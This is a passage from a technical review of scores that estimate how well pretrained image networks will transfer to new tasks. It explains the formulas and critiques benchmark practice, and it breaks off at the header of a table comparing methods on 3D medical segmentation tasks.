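LEEP also depends on how confident the old head is. If it gave both trucks 0.6 for "car" and both wolves 0.6 for "dog", a new head could still separate the classes perfectly, but LEEP would fall to −0.654, close to the score of a useless model. Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* that two models with identical feature extractors but different old heads get different LEEP scores.

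LEEP and NCE can't be computed for self-supervised networks such as SimCLR and MoCo, which have no classification head from pretraining. Other networks have a head, but its classes have little to do with the target images. This was the case for the texture photographs on which both scores had a negative weighted τ in the LogME paper. It is also true of flowers, since hardly any of ImageNet's categories are flowers. On a dataset of 102 flower types, Pándy and colleagues found a weighted τ of −0.46 for LEEP. However, they took their LEEP code from LogME's public repository, so the bugs that affected the LogME paper's figures may also affect this one.

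Nguyen and colleagues report correlations above 0.94 between LEEP and accuracy, but they fixed one network and varied the task, so this is little evidence that LEEP can choose between models. Their tasks used between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, and both accuracy and LEEP usually fall as classes are added. When every task had five classes and only 50 images per class, the correlations for CIFAR-100 fell to between 0.40 and 0.80. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) showed that the number of classes and the imbalance between them affect both LEEP and NCE. When Nguyen and colleagues compared nine networks on one target dataset, they concluded that none of the scores they tried was a good predictor of accuracy after full fine-tuning.

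N-LEEP removes the need for an old head. Li, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, first reduce the features to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters, to the reduced features *s*. The probability that an image belongs to cluster *v* takes the place of the old head's output in the LEEP formula:

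$$P(v \mid x) \propto \pi_v\,\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)$$

Here π_v is the cluster's share of the images, μ_v its centre and Σ_v its spread. Li and colleagues argue that because the clusters come from the target data, these probabilities are more trustworthy than the old head's, which are often overconfident. The method works for self-supervised models but needs enough images to fit the clusters. Li and colleagues use five clusters per class, so a bird dataset with about 30 images per class has about six per cluster.

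### How far apart the classes lie

H-score dispenses with the old classes altogether and compares the spread between the new classes with the total spread of the features. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, which first appeared in 2019, define it as

$$H(f) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathrm{cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid y]\big)\Big)$$

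The second covariance replaces each image's feature with the average feature of its class. With a single feature, H-score is the share of the variance that lies between classes. Model A from the LogME example gave the features 2, 1, −1 and −2, with the first two images in one class. The class averages are 1.5 and −1.5. The variance between them is 2.25 and the total variance is 2.5, so the H-score is 0.9.

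H-score is unreliable when a model has more features than there are images. The private-feature model from the LogME section gets an H-score of 1, the highest possible value with two classes, and ranks above model A. The table also includes GBC, which is described next. GBC values closer to 0 are better.

| | LogME | H-score | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.823 | 0.90 | −0.21 |
| Model B | −1.394 | 0.44 | −1.27 |
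| Private features | −1.419 | 1.00 | −1.21 |

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the problem on artificial data with 1,000 features and ten classes. In small samples, H-score was about 75 times its value in a sample of a million. Their remedy, called shrinkage, mixes the measured covariance with a plain one that has the same average variance σ in every direction and no correlations:

$$H_\alpha(f) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{cov}(f) + \alpha\sigma I\big]^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid y]\big)\Big)$$

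A standard formula sets α from the data, making it higher when the measured covariance is less reliable. For the private features, α = 1 and the score drops from 1 to 0.

H-score also rests on an assumption that shrinkage does not address. Bao and colleagues derive the score as an approximation to the usual classification loss. Ding, Chen and colleagues point out that the approximation holds only if the features and labels are weakly related, whereas a good pretrained model produces features that are strongly related to the labels. Bao and colleagues also say that their interpretation is exact only if the newly trained layers are linear, though they found that the score still tracked results even when the layers were not linear.

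GBC, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures how much the classes overlap. Pándy and colleagues describe each class by a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and covariance Σ, then calculate a distance between every two classes:

$$D_B(i,j) = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_i - \mu_j)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i - \mu_j) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_i + \Sigma_j}{2}$$

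$$\text{GBC} = -\sum_{i \neq j} e^{-D_B(i,j)}$$

The distance grows as the means move apart or the spreads become less alike. Taking the exponential of the negative distance gives an overlap between 0 and 1. For model A the distance is 2.25, so the overlap is 0.105. The score is the negative sum of the overlaps, with the pair counted in both orders, which gives −0.21.

Pándy and colleagues reduce every model's features to 64 dimensions with PCA, but a full covariance in 64 dimensions still has 2,080 separate entries, far too many to estimate from about 30 bird images per class. They therefore model each class as a round cloud, with the same variance in every direction.

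Real classes may spread more in some directions than in others. Suppose two classes form long, thin strips side by side. Both have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first feature and 10 along the second, and their means differ only along the first, by 2. A straight line separates them almost perfectly, and the full formula gives a distance of 50, which means practically no overlap. Using a single variance for both features gives a distance of 0.01 and an overlap of 0.99.

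The exponential can also make the values hard to compare. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, found that the overlap varied by about eight orders of magnitude across five datasets, so it reports the distance instead. Using the distance doesn't change the ranking when there are two classes, but it can when there are more, because the sum of overlaps depends mostly on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, while a sum of distances depends mostly on the easiest pairs.

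### Mutual information, error bounds and energy

TransRate estimates the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much knowing an image's label reduces the uncertainty about its feature:

$$I(F;Y) = H(F) - H(F \mid Y)$$

Exact entropies are hard to compute for features with hundreds of dimensions. According to the survey by Ding and colleagues, TransRate approximates them with the coding rate, roughly the amount of information needed to store the features with a small permitted error. The estimate needs many images per class and a suitable permitted error. If the error is tiny and images are few, every image looks unique, and even features specific to individual images seem to determine the labels. TransRate can also be slow. In *Occam's model*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) timed it at 56 seconds on one network, compared with 0.43 seconds for LogME.

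PACTran uses a bound on the error that a model will make on new data. The bound comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which studies a whole distribution of classifiers instead of a single one. Let *P* be the distribution before training and *Q* the distribution after it. With high probability, the expected error on new data satisfies

$$L(Q, D) \le \hat{L}(Q, S) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + C$$

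Here *L̂* is the error on the target images *S*, and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution. A classifier that fits the images well only by moving far from its starting point therefore gets no credit for the fit. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and *C* is the same for every model, so PACTran ignores it. The score is the lowest value that any *Q* can reach:

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\int P(h)\,e^{-\lambda \hat{L}(h,S)}\,dh$$

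If λ is the number of images and *L̂* is the standard classification loss, the integral is the evidence from the LogME section, calculated with a probability model for classes instead of a regression. The score is a bound on error, so lower values are better. Ding, Chen and colleagues derive three versions. Two, with Dirichlet and Gamma priors, use a table from old classes to new ones as LEEP does, but average over all possible tables instead of building one from counts. They need the pretrained model's original classification head or a Gaussian mixture. The third, with a Gaussian prior, needs only features, but finding its best *Q* requires gradient optimisation.

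Ding, Chen and colleagues prefer the classification loss to LogME's squared error because it matches the loss used in fine-tuning. In the longer LogME paper, however, the class model did worse than the regression. PACTran's bound assumes a frozen feature extractor, so the score, like LogME, does not account for how full fine-tuning changes the features.

ETran measures how familiar the target images are to the model. An energy score is a single number computed from the network's outputs *f*ₖ for an image, commonly

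$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Energy tends to be low for images that resemble a model's training data and high for others. According to the survey by Ding and colleagues, ETran treats a target dataset's closer resemblance to the training data as a sign of better transfer. Energy doesn't use the labels, though. If the task were to identify which camera took each ordinary animal photograph, the images would resemble an ImageNet model's training data, but the model's features might not distinguish the cameras. ETran therefore adds a second score that uses the labels to measure how well the classes separate.

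### Predicting what fine-tuning does to the features

All the scores above are computed from features that fine-tuning will change. SFDA, introduced by Shao, Zhao and colleagues in *Not All Models Are Equal* (2022), is designed to imitate that change. They observed that fine-tuning pulls the classes apart, and that models fit the easy images early in training and differ mainly on the hard ones.

SFDA imitates the separation with a linear projection *U*, chosen to push class averages apart while keeping each class compact:

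$$U = \arg\max_U \frac{|U^T S_B U|}{|U^T[(1-\lambda)S_W + \lambda I]\,U|}$$

*S*_B measures the scatter between classes and *S*_W the scatter within them. The term λ*I* keeps the calculation stable. It is weaker for models with more scatter within classes, so the projection compacts those classes more. SFDA then calculates *p*ₙ, the probability that a simple classifier on the projected features assigns to the correct label of image *n*.

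Next comes the step that deals with hard images, called confidence mixing or ConfMix. It moves each image's original feature towards the mean of all the other classes, and moves it further if the classifier was unsure:

$$\bar{x}_n = p_n\,\hat{x}_n + (1 - p_n)\,\mu_{\text{other}}$$

In model A, images in the first class move toward the second class's mean, −1.5. If the classifier gave the image at 2 a probability of 0.9 for its correct class, the image would move only to 1.65. If it gave the image at 1 a probability of 0.6, the image would move to 0, halfway between the two class means. SFDA then refits the projection and the classifier on the moved features and adds up the new log-probabilities to get the score. The score therefore falls more for a model with many uncertain images than for one that classified most of them confidently.

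SFDA's linear projection can only recombine features that the network already computes, while fine-tuning can create new ones. SFDA also needs enough images, because with more features than images, a projection can usually separate even randomly labelled classes, and only the λ*I* term limits this. The classifier assumes that after projection every class has the same spread, equal in all directions, so the score can be inaccurate for a dataset with one very varied class.

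Another approach compares the features with the state that long training tends to produce, which researchers call neural collapse. Near the end of training, the features of each class bunch around one point, these points spread out evenly, and the head behaves like a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class centre. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset*, turned the three properties into a score called NCTI:

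$$S_{vc} = -\sum_c \lVert Z_c \rVert_*, \qquad S_{seli} = \lVert H \rVert_*, \qquad S_{ncc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i(y_i)$$

The double bars with a star mean the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is large if the matrix's rows vary in many directions. *H* holds the features, and *Z*_c holds the probabilities that a nearest-centre classifier gives to the images of class *c*. *S*_ncc is the average probability of the correct label. *S*_vc is higher when images of the same class get similar predictions, and *S*_seli is higher when the features spread widely overall. *S*_vc alone would favour a model that gives every class equal probability for every image, so *S*_ncc is needed to penalise that.

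The three terms differ greatly in size, so Wang and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 for the worst model in the zoo to 1 for the best, then add them. As a result, adding a third model can change the order of two others. Suppose model P scores 10 and model Q scores 8 on the first term, P scores 0.8 and Q scores 0.9 on the second, and they tie on the third. In a zoo of two, each leads by a full point on one rescaled term, so their totals are equal. Adding a model that scores 0 on the first term and 0.8 on the second cuts P's lead on the first to 0.2 but leaves Q's lead on the second at 1, so Q ranks above P.

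Two findings support using collapse to compare models before fine-tuning. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that public ImageNet models reached higher accuracy on a new dataset when their features were more collapsed on it. *Unleashing the power of Neural Collapse for Transferability Estimation* (2023), which introduced the FaCe score, tracked several models through fine-tuning on two datasets and found that their ranking by collapse stayed mostly the same.

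*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), however, found on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 that models with more collapse transferred *worse*. The results are compatible because that study measured collapse on the models' training data, while NCTI and FaCe measure it on the target data. A model that squeezes all its training images of dogs into one point has discarded the differences between breeds, which a later task might need. However, Ding and colleagues describe a method called TMI that rewards *larger* spread within target classes, and they call the disagreement unresolved.

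Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that collapse appears late in training, after the network has already learned to separate the classes. A model could therefore be a good starting point without showing any sign of collapse. *Model Transferability Informed by Embedding's Topology* supports this timing, since its measures of the shape of the feature cloud tracked collapse late in training but differed from it significantly early on.

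Their own score, INT, measures only the average distance between images of different classes:

$$\text{INT} = \sum_{a \neq b}\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b}\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Singh and colleagues start from a proof that any standard classification head is equivalent to a rule that compares an image's distances to a set of class centres. The loss should therefore be low if images lie far from the centres of other classes. They do not know where fine-tuning will put the centres, so they use distances between images instead. They expect small changes to the features to reduce the remaining loss.

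The loss also depends on the distance from an image to its *own* class centre, but the derivation drops this term. INT can therefore be high for features that are merely spread out. Model A scores 6, but a feature with the values 10 and −10 in both classes scores 20, although it carries no information about the label. Multiplying all of a model's features by ten also multiplies its INT by ten, without making the classes any easier to separate.

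In its main test, on vision transformers (a newer kind of image network) and seven datasets, INT had an average weighted τ of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for TransRate, the best of the older scores. INT's average fell to 0.23 on larger versions of the same networks. Replacing ordinary distance with cosine distance, which ignores the length of the feature vectors, lowered the 0.70 to −0.16. Much of INT's success in that test therefore seems to come from the length of the feature vectors, which class separation alone would not explain.

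## Why the usual benchmark overstates these scores

Most of the scores described so far owe their reputation to tests that closely resemble the one in the LogME paper. The models are eleven networks pretrained on ImageNet: four ResNets (with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers), three DenseNets (with 121, 169 and 201 layers), GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. The target datasets are common image collections such as CIFAR-10, Pets and the aircraft photographs. The usual measure is the weighted τ between the scores and fine-tuned accuracy. Singh and colleagues call this the standard benchmark and list LogME, H-score, TransRate, SFDA, ETran and NCTI among the scores that rely on it.

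Seven of the eleven networks come from just two designs in different sizes, and within a design the larger network usually performs better. MobileNet and MNASNet, built for phones and other small devices, consistently rank near the bottom. A score can therefore get a high τ on this benchmark mainly by ranking larger networks higher.

### A fixed order does better than the scores

To test how well size alone would rank the models, Singh and colleagues used one fixed order for every dataset, without looking at any images: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet, MNASNet. The table compares this order's weighted τ with that of six scores.

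| Dataset | GBC | TransRate | SFDA | H-score | N-LEEP | LogME | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −0.12 | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| DTD | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Food | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
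| Pets | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The fixed order has the highest value on five datasets and ties with H-score on CIFAR-10. It does well because the true ranking changes little from one dataset to the next. Singh and colleagues found ResNet-152 in first place on eight of ten datasets, so always picking it would have given a simple regret of zero on those eight. Even a perfect score could beat the fixed order by only 0.09 on average, which leaves almost no room for a score to show that it has detected anything about a particular dataset.

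The 0.91 figure is probably somewhat optimistic, though, because Singh and colleagues present the order after examining the true rankings, and a list written in advance might have done worse. They describe the order as a heuristic that combines model size with an alternation between ResNets and DenseNets. Size alone would not produce it, because Inception v3 has about three times as many weights as DenseNet-121 yet is three places lower in the order.

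The true rankings also differ between research groups. In the LogME paper, Inception v3 was the most accurate of the ten networks on the aircraft photographs. The fixed order puts Inception v3 ninth, so if that network had also been the most accurate in the standard benchmark, the order's weighted τ on that dataset could not have exceeded about 0.56. It was 0.84, so a different network must have been the most accurate after the benchmark's fine-tuning. A fixed order that closely matches one group's results may therefore mislead another group.

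### Removing the large networks

If size explains much of the scores' success, they should do worse when the zoo contains fewer large networks. *How NOT to benchmark your transferability estimation metric* (Singh et al., 2026) tested this by removing ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 one after another and recomputing the weighted τ each time. With seven networks left, every score had a weighted τ below 0.6 on every dataset except DTD and Pets. For each score, removing a single network also caused a steep drop in τ on at least one dataset. The paper concludes that the scores could not be used to distinguish two models of similar size.

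Some of the drop could be chance. For a score unrelated to accuracy, plain τ has a standard deviation of about 0.23 with eleven models and 0.32 with seven, so a single value on one dataset is less reliable in the smaller zoo. But chance is unlikely to explain drops across most scores and datasets. The paper doesn't report how the fixed order does on the seven remaining networks, which would help because removing the easiest pairs makes the task harder for any method.

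Singh and colleagues also asked whether a larger gap between two scores means a larger gap in accuracy, which matters to a user deciding whether a slower model is worth using. A perfect ranking does not guarantee this. Suppose three models have accuracies of 90, 80 and 79 and scores of 3, 2 and 0. The order is right, but the score gap is 1 for the ten-point difference in accuracy and 2 for the one-point difference. On the Pets dataset, two pairs of networks each had a LogME difference of 0.09, but accuracy differed by 2.5 points in one pair and 0.5 in the other.

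To measure this for whole zoos, they took the differences in accuracy *A* and in score *T* for all pairs of models and calculated the Pearson correlation between them, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The correlation was weak for nearly every score. The test is less new than it looks, because with every pair counted in both directions

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}(A_i - A_j)(T_i - T_j) = 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, T)$$

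The correlation between score gaps and accuracy gaps equals the ordinary Pearson correlation between scores and accuracies, because taking gaps between pairs of models doubles the covariance and the variances alike. The early H-score and LEEP papers reported this Pearson correlation. Later papers switched to τ, since a score can rank models perfectly and still have a low Pearson correlation if its relation to accuracy is curved. Weak correlations therefore show that the size of a score gap tells users little about the difference in accuracy, but they add little to the evidence about rankings. LogME's gaps were still fairly informative for the best networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food.

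### An earlier warning from a mixed zoo

Four years earlier, a different benchmark had shown that a crude rule could outdo published scores. In *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman trained four kinds of network on each of eight datasets and transferred the resulting 32 models to six target datasets, excluding transfers from a dataset to itself. Each scoring method could use at most 500 labelled target images. Their rule needs no images and adds the number of layers in the network to the logarithm of the number of pretraining and target images.

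They also tried two simple classifiers on the frozen features. One gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour. The other is a logistic regression trained on half the images and tested on the other half. The table shows each method's mean Pearson correlation with fine-tuned accuracy, before and after adding the network's depth to the score.

| Method | Alone | With depth added |
|---|---|---|
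| H-score | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| NCE | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| LEEP | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Depth-and-data rule | 0.51 | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Bolya and colleagues added depth as a stand-in for how much a network can change during fine-tuning, which none of these methods measures, and this improved every method they tried. The rule works almost entirely because of depth. When they compared only models of the same design pretrained on different datasets, the rule's correlation fell to 0.07, while the nearest-neighbour classifier still had a correlation of 0.67.

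The test put the published scores at a disadvantage in some ways. NCE, LEEP and H-score all improved considerably with more than 500 images. H-score also did worse because the networks had different numbers of features. Reducing every network's features to 32 dimensions raised its correlation from −0.05 to 0.56, higher than the rule's. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar with nine ImageNet networks on small samples of CIFAR-100. Their shrinkage version of H-score had a correlation of 0.02 with accuracy, which rose to 0.86 when they projected all features to 128 dimensions. A score can therefore do badly because of how it was computed.

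### 715,000 versions of the experiment

Published comparisons of the scores often contradict each other. For example, NCE beats LEEP in the LogME paper but loses to it in others. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) tested how much these results depend on the experimental set-up. They varied the pool of candidate models, the target dataset, and the measure of agreement (Pearson correlation, τ, weighted τ, or the chosen model's accuracy as a share of the best model's).

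Their first scenario was semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. They trained one network design on each of 17 datasets, such as street scenes and indoor rooms, and used each dataset in turn as the target. From the 16 remaining models, they formed every possible pool of 11, which gives 4,368 pools per target. With 17 targets and four measures, this makes about 297,000 experiments. The second scenario was image classification with 19 network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and nine target datasets. Testing every possible pool of 14 networks added about 418,000 experiments.

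The table shows how often each score was the best of the five, averaged over the four measures.

| Score | Segmentation, one design with different pretraining data | Classification, different designs with the same pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% |

N-LEEP ranked last in one scenario and clearly first in the other. In the second scenario, it won between 80% and 93% of the experiments by the three correlation measures, but by the accuracy of the chosen model, LogME won 53% and N-LEEP won 30%. A user who will fine-tune just one network has more reason to care about that accuracy.

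Agostinelli and colleagues measured this instability by taking pairs of experiments that differed in a single choice and computing τ between their two rankings of the five scores. Changing the target dataset altered the rankings most, with an average τ of 0.23 in segmentation and 0.62 in classification. At a τ of 0.23, the rankings from two target datasets put a pair of scores in the same order only about 62% of the time. Changing the measure gave 0.53 and 0.69, and changing the pool of models gave 0.60 and 0.80.

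The last pair of figures probably understates how much the choice of models matters. Any two pools of 14 networks out of 19 share at least nine, whereas two target datasets share nothing. The 715,000 experiments also reuse the same fine-tuning results, 272 for segmentation and 171 for classification, so they provide much less independent evidence than 715,000 separate experiments would. The study also didn't test the effect of the random sample of target images, the source of variation that Claßen and colleagues found in the breast-ultrasound data.

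Singh and colleagues' results are equally fragile. LogME has the highest mean of the six scores they compare, at 0.57 against 0.55 for N-LEEP, but without the aircraft photographs N-LEEP would lead by 0.77 to 0.61.

A high win rate doesn't mean that a score is good, because the best of five poor scores still wins. Agostinelli and colleagues did not compare the scores with a fixed order of models or a rule based on size, so their study doesn't show whether N-LEEP would have beaten either one. In the classification scenario, the zoo again includes several sizes of ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet, and N-LEEP may have benefited from that. LogME's lead in segmentation doesn't have this problem, since all the candidates had the same design and size.

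### A bias towards the number of classes

Some papers instead fix one network and test whether the scores predict which of many target datasets it will do best on. Agostinelli and colleagues built such a test from four large datasets, drawing 100 subsets from each by sampling between 2% and 100% of the classes. They added a baseline that ranked the subsets only by number of classes. Its mean weighted τ was 0.87, close to the 0.90 of GBC, the best of the scores tested.

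LogME's mean was −0.78, the worst of all. This may be because LogME tends to rise with the number of classes, as the formula for uninformative features given earlier suggests, while accuracy tends to fall. When every smaller dataset had exactly half the classes, LogME's mean rose to 0.46 and GBC's fell to 0.54.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran almost the same test on CIFAR-100 and reached the opposite verdict. LogME had a correlation of 0.96, while LEEP and NCE had −0.95. The difference lies in what they compared the scores with. They argued that a task with ten classes is harder than one with five, so plain accuracy is unfair, and they replaced it with relative accuracy, the gain over random guessing:

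$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/C}{1/C} = C \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

Here *C* is the number of classes. A network with 95% accuracy on two classes gets 0.9, and one with 70% accuracy on 100 classes gets 69. Over a range of 2 to 100 classes, this measure depends mostly on *C*. LogME also rises with *C*, so it appears to predict the measure very well, while LEEP and NCE fall with *C* and appear to predict it very badly. We can learn little from either 0.96 or −0.78 about how well LogME recognises a suitable task.

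Class imbalance has a similar effect. If one of two classes has five times as many images as the other, always guessing the larger class gives 83% accuracy. The imbalance also makes the labels less uncertain, which raises NCE and LEEP, so accuracy and score rise together even if the features are useless. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed dividing each score by the entropy of the labels, which measures their uncertainty, and then adding 1. In the test with varying numbers of classes, this raised the correlation of NCE from −0.95 to 0.66 for one network, VGG19, but only to −0.74 for ResNet-50.

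This bias mostly disappears when models are compared on a single dataset, because they are all scored on the same classes in the same proportions. Good results from a single network may therefore not carry over to choosing between models. Bolya and colleagues found that NCE had a correlation of 0.79 when they varied the target dataset and 0.02 when they varied the model.

### Other pretraining data, smaller networks and partial training

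The standard benchmark also holds fixed two things that vary in practice, the pretraining dataset and the fine-tuning method. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) varied both. It trained the same eleven network designs on four datasets besides ImageNet, which gave five zoos, each with a single pretraining dataset. The table shows the mean weighted τ after full fine-tuning, over 10 or 11 target datasets.

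| Pretraining dataset | ETran | SFDA | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.562 | 0.501 | 0.534 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 0.425 | 0.322 | 0.385 |
| Flowers | 0.326 | 0.514 | 0.395 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.245 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.143 | 0.292 | 0.261 |

ETran, the best of the three on ImageNet models, fell from 0.562 to 0.143 when the models had learned from CIFAR-100. LogME lost about half its τ. SFDA held up with the Flowers models, where it did slightly better than with ImageNet ones. (The paper gives SFDA's mean for Caltech-101 as 0.211, but the ten values behind it average 0.323, the figure used here.)

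Kazemi and colleagues do not establish why the scores fall. Networks trained on small datasets may have poorer features, so fine-tuning changes them more and the frozen features predict the result less well. Each zoo has a single pretraining dataset, so the test also doesn't show whether a score can compare a CIFAR-100 network with an ImageNet one, a comparison users often have to make.

Kazemi and colleagues then restricted the zoos to groups of progressively larger networks. All the scores did worse on groups of smaller networks, for both ImageNet and CIFAR-100 models. This agrees with what Singh and colleagues found when they removed the largest networks. Kazemi and colleagues' own label-free score was steadier.

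Finally, they compared full fine-tuning with head-only training, which leaves the feature extractor frozen. With ImageNet models, LogME's mean weighted τ fell slightly under head-only training, from 0.534 to 0.501, even though this training should suit its formula, which assumes a linear rule on frozen features. ETran's and SFDA's fell too, to 0.431 and 0.453. Over all five pretraining datasets, LogME averaged 0.316 with head-only training and 0.358 with full fine-tuning. The most likely reason is that they trained the heads for only two passes through the data, so the resulting accuracies may partly reflect how fast each head learns.

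### Is the benchmark weak, or are the scores?

A fixed ranking of models nearly solves the standard benchmark, so the benchmark can't show whether a score contains any further information. This is a weakness of the benchmark and doesn't show that the scores are weak. Testing the scores requires zoos in which size alone doesn't predict which models perform best.

In *Occam's model*, which introduced INT, Singh and colleagues tested the older scores on models from six families of vision transformer and seven varied datasets. The mean weighted τ was −0.33 for LogME, −0.39 for N-LEEP, −0.28 for NCTI and −0.11 for SFDA. ETran and TransRate did better, at 0.37 and 0.38, but both fell below zero on larger versions of the networks. The values are noisy because there were so few models, and Singh and colleagues chose those models while proposing a competing score. Even so, LogME's τ was negative on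 six of the seven datasets, so a user who followed it would often have done worse than by picking at random.

Other results are more encouraging. The same paper includes a zoo of ten self-supervised models, all with the ResNet-50 design, so size can't explain any success there. SFDA averaged 0.75 on three datasets and LogME averaged 0.38. Kazemi and colleagues used a similar zoo on a wider range of targets and found 0.69 for SFDA and 0.41 for LogME. Neither group checked whether a fixed order of the ten models would have done as well.

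The best evidence that frozen features carry useful information comes from Bolya and colleagues. In their mixed zoo, the correlation was 0.51 for the depth-and-data rule alone, 0.61 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, and 0.68 for the classifier with depth added. Adding depth would not have helped if the features had merely reflected depth. Li and colleagues, who built their own benchmark to test N-LEEP, also reported that how easily a straight boundary separates the classes in a network's features is a strong indicator of transfer. So the idea behind LogME seems sound, even if particular formulas for it are unreliable.

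Agostinelli and colleagues argue instead that, although single experiments contradict each other, a verdict that aggregates many of them is stable enough to act on within one scenario. That would mean using LogME to choose between segmentation models with different pretraining data, and N-LEEP to choose between ImageNet architectures. This advice is better than relying on any single paper's table, but it applies only to situations that resemble one of the scenarios, and the win rates behind it don't show how much accuracy the user gains.

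Singh and colleagues recommend building better benchmarks instead. They advise using networks of distinct designs but similar size, choosing datasets on which different networks win, and reporting how τ changes when each model is left out. This could make the problem artificially hard if the same few models are in reality best at nearly everything, and there is some evidence for that outside vision. Zhang et al. (2026) found in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that a single underlying factor accounts for almost all the differences between language models once every model has been fine-tuned, so different tasks rank them in nearly the same order. Singh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by advising researchers to ask whether a task needs transferability estimation at all if no variety of winners is possible. Users who can't simply choose the biggest model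 because of a size limit would still need such estimates.

A score can still be useful if it only shortens the list of models worth fine-tuning, since fine-tuning three candidates takes far less compute than fine-tuning eleven. On the standard benchmark, however, a fixed list of ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 and ResNet-101 also works. It included the best model on at least eight of the ten datasets and the runner-up on all ten. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) compared 23 candidates on 14 tasks and found no model that was in the top three on every task. A fixed list would be less dependable there, but the paper's new score, InsightRank, did not put the best model on its three-model shortlist for any of the classification and regression tasks.

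## Results on medical images and language tasks

Most of the tests described so far used photographs of everyday objects, animals and scenes. Medical scans look very different and often come with few labels, and the model may have to label every point in the image instead of the image as a whole. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, from October 2026, tests several scores under these conditions.

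### Twenty-three models for 3D scans

The benchmark has 23 candidate networks, of which 21 are pretrained and two start from random weights to show performance without pretraining. Eleven are convolutional networks and twelve are transformers. Most were pretrained without labels on OpenMind, a collection of about 114,000 3D head-and-neck scans. The researchers fine-tuned every candidate on 14 tasks. Nine are segmentation tasks, in which the model marks the exact region of an organ, blood vessel or tumour. In the other five, the model predicts one fact per patient, such as brain age, a gene mutation or survival time.

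The ranking of these models changes from task to task, unlike that of the ImageNet networks in the standard benchmark. Seven different models came first on the nine segmentation tasks. One convolutional network was the best at marking multiple sclerosis lesions but 21st at marking brain arteries. Pretraining didn't always help. A convolutional network with random weights came second at estimating brain age, ahead of all seven networks of the same design that had trained on the full OpenMind collection.

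Segmentation researchers measure quality with the Dice score. Let *P* be the set of voxels (3D pixels) that the model marks and *T* the set that truly belongs to the target:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

If a tumour fills 1,000 voxels and the model marks 1,000, of which 800 are correct, the Dice score is 1,600/2,000, or 80%. If a user can fine-tune only three of the 23 candidate models, the loss is the best Dice score among all 23 minus the best among those three.

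The table compares the methods on four segmentation tasks: head-and-neck tumours, kidneys with tumours, and two kinds of target in the heart's arteries. CC-FV, from 2023, is the only older score here designed for segmentation. It is higher when features of the same tissue are similar across patients but features vary widely over the whole scan. The fixed order sorts the models by their average rank on five other segmentation tasks. The correlation is τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that corrects for ties.

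| Method | τ-b | Best model on three-model shortlist | Dice points lost with shortlist | Dice points lost with first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
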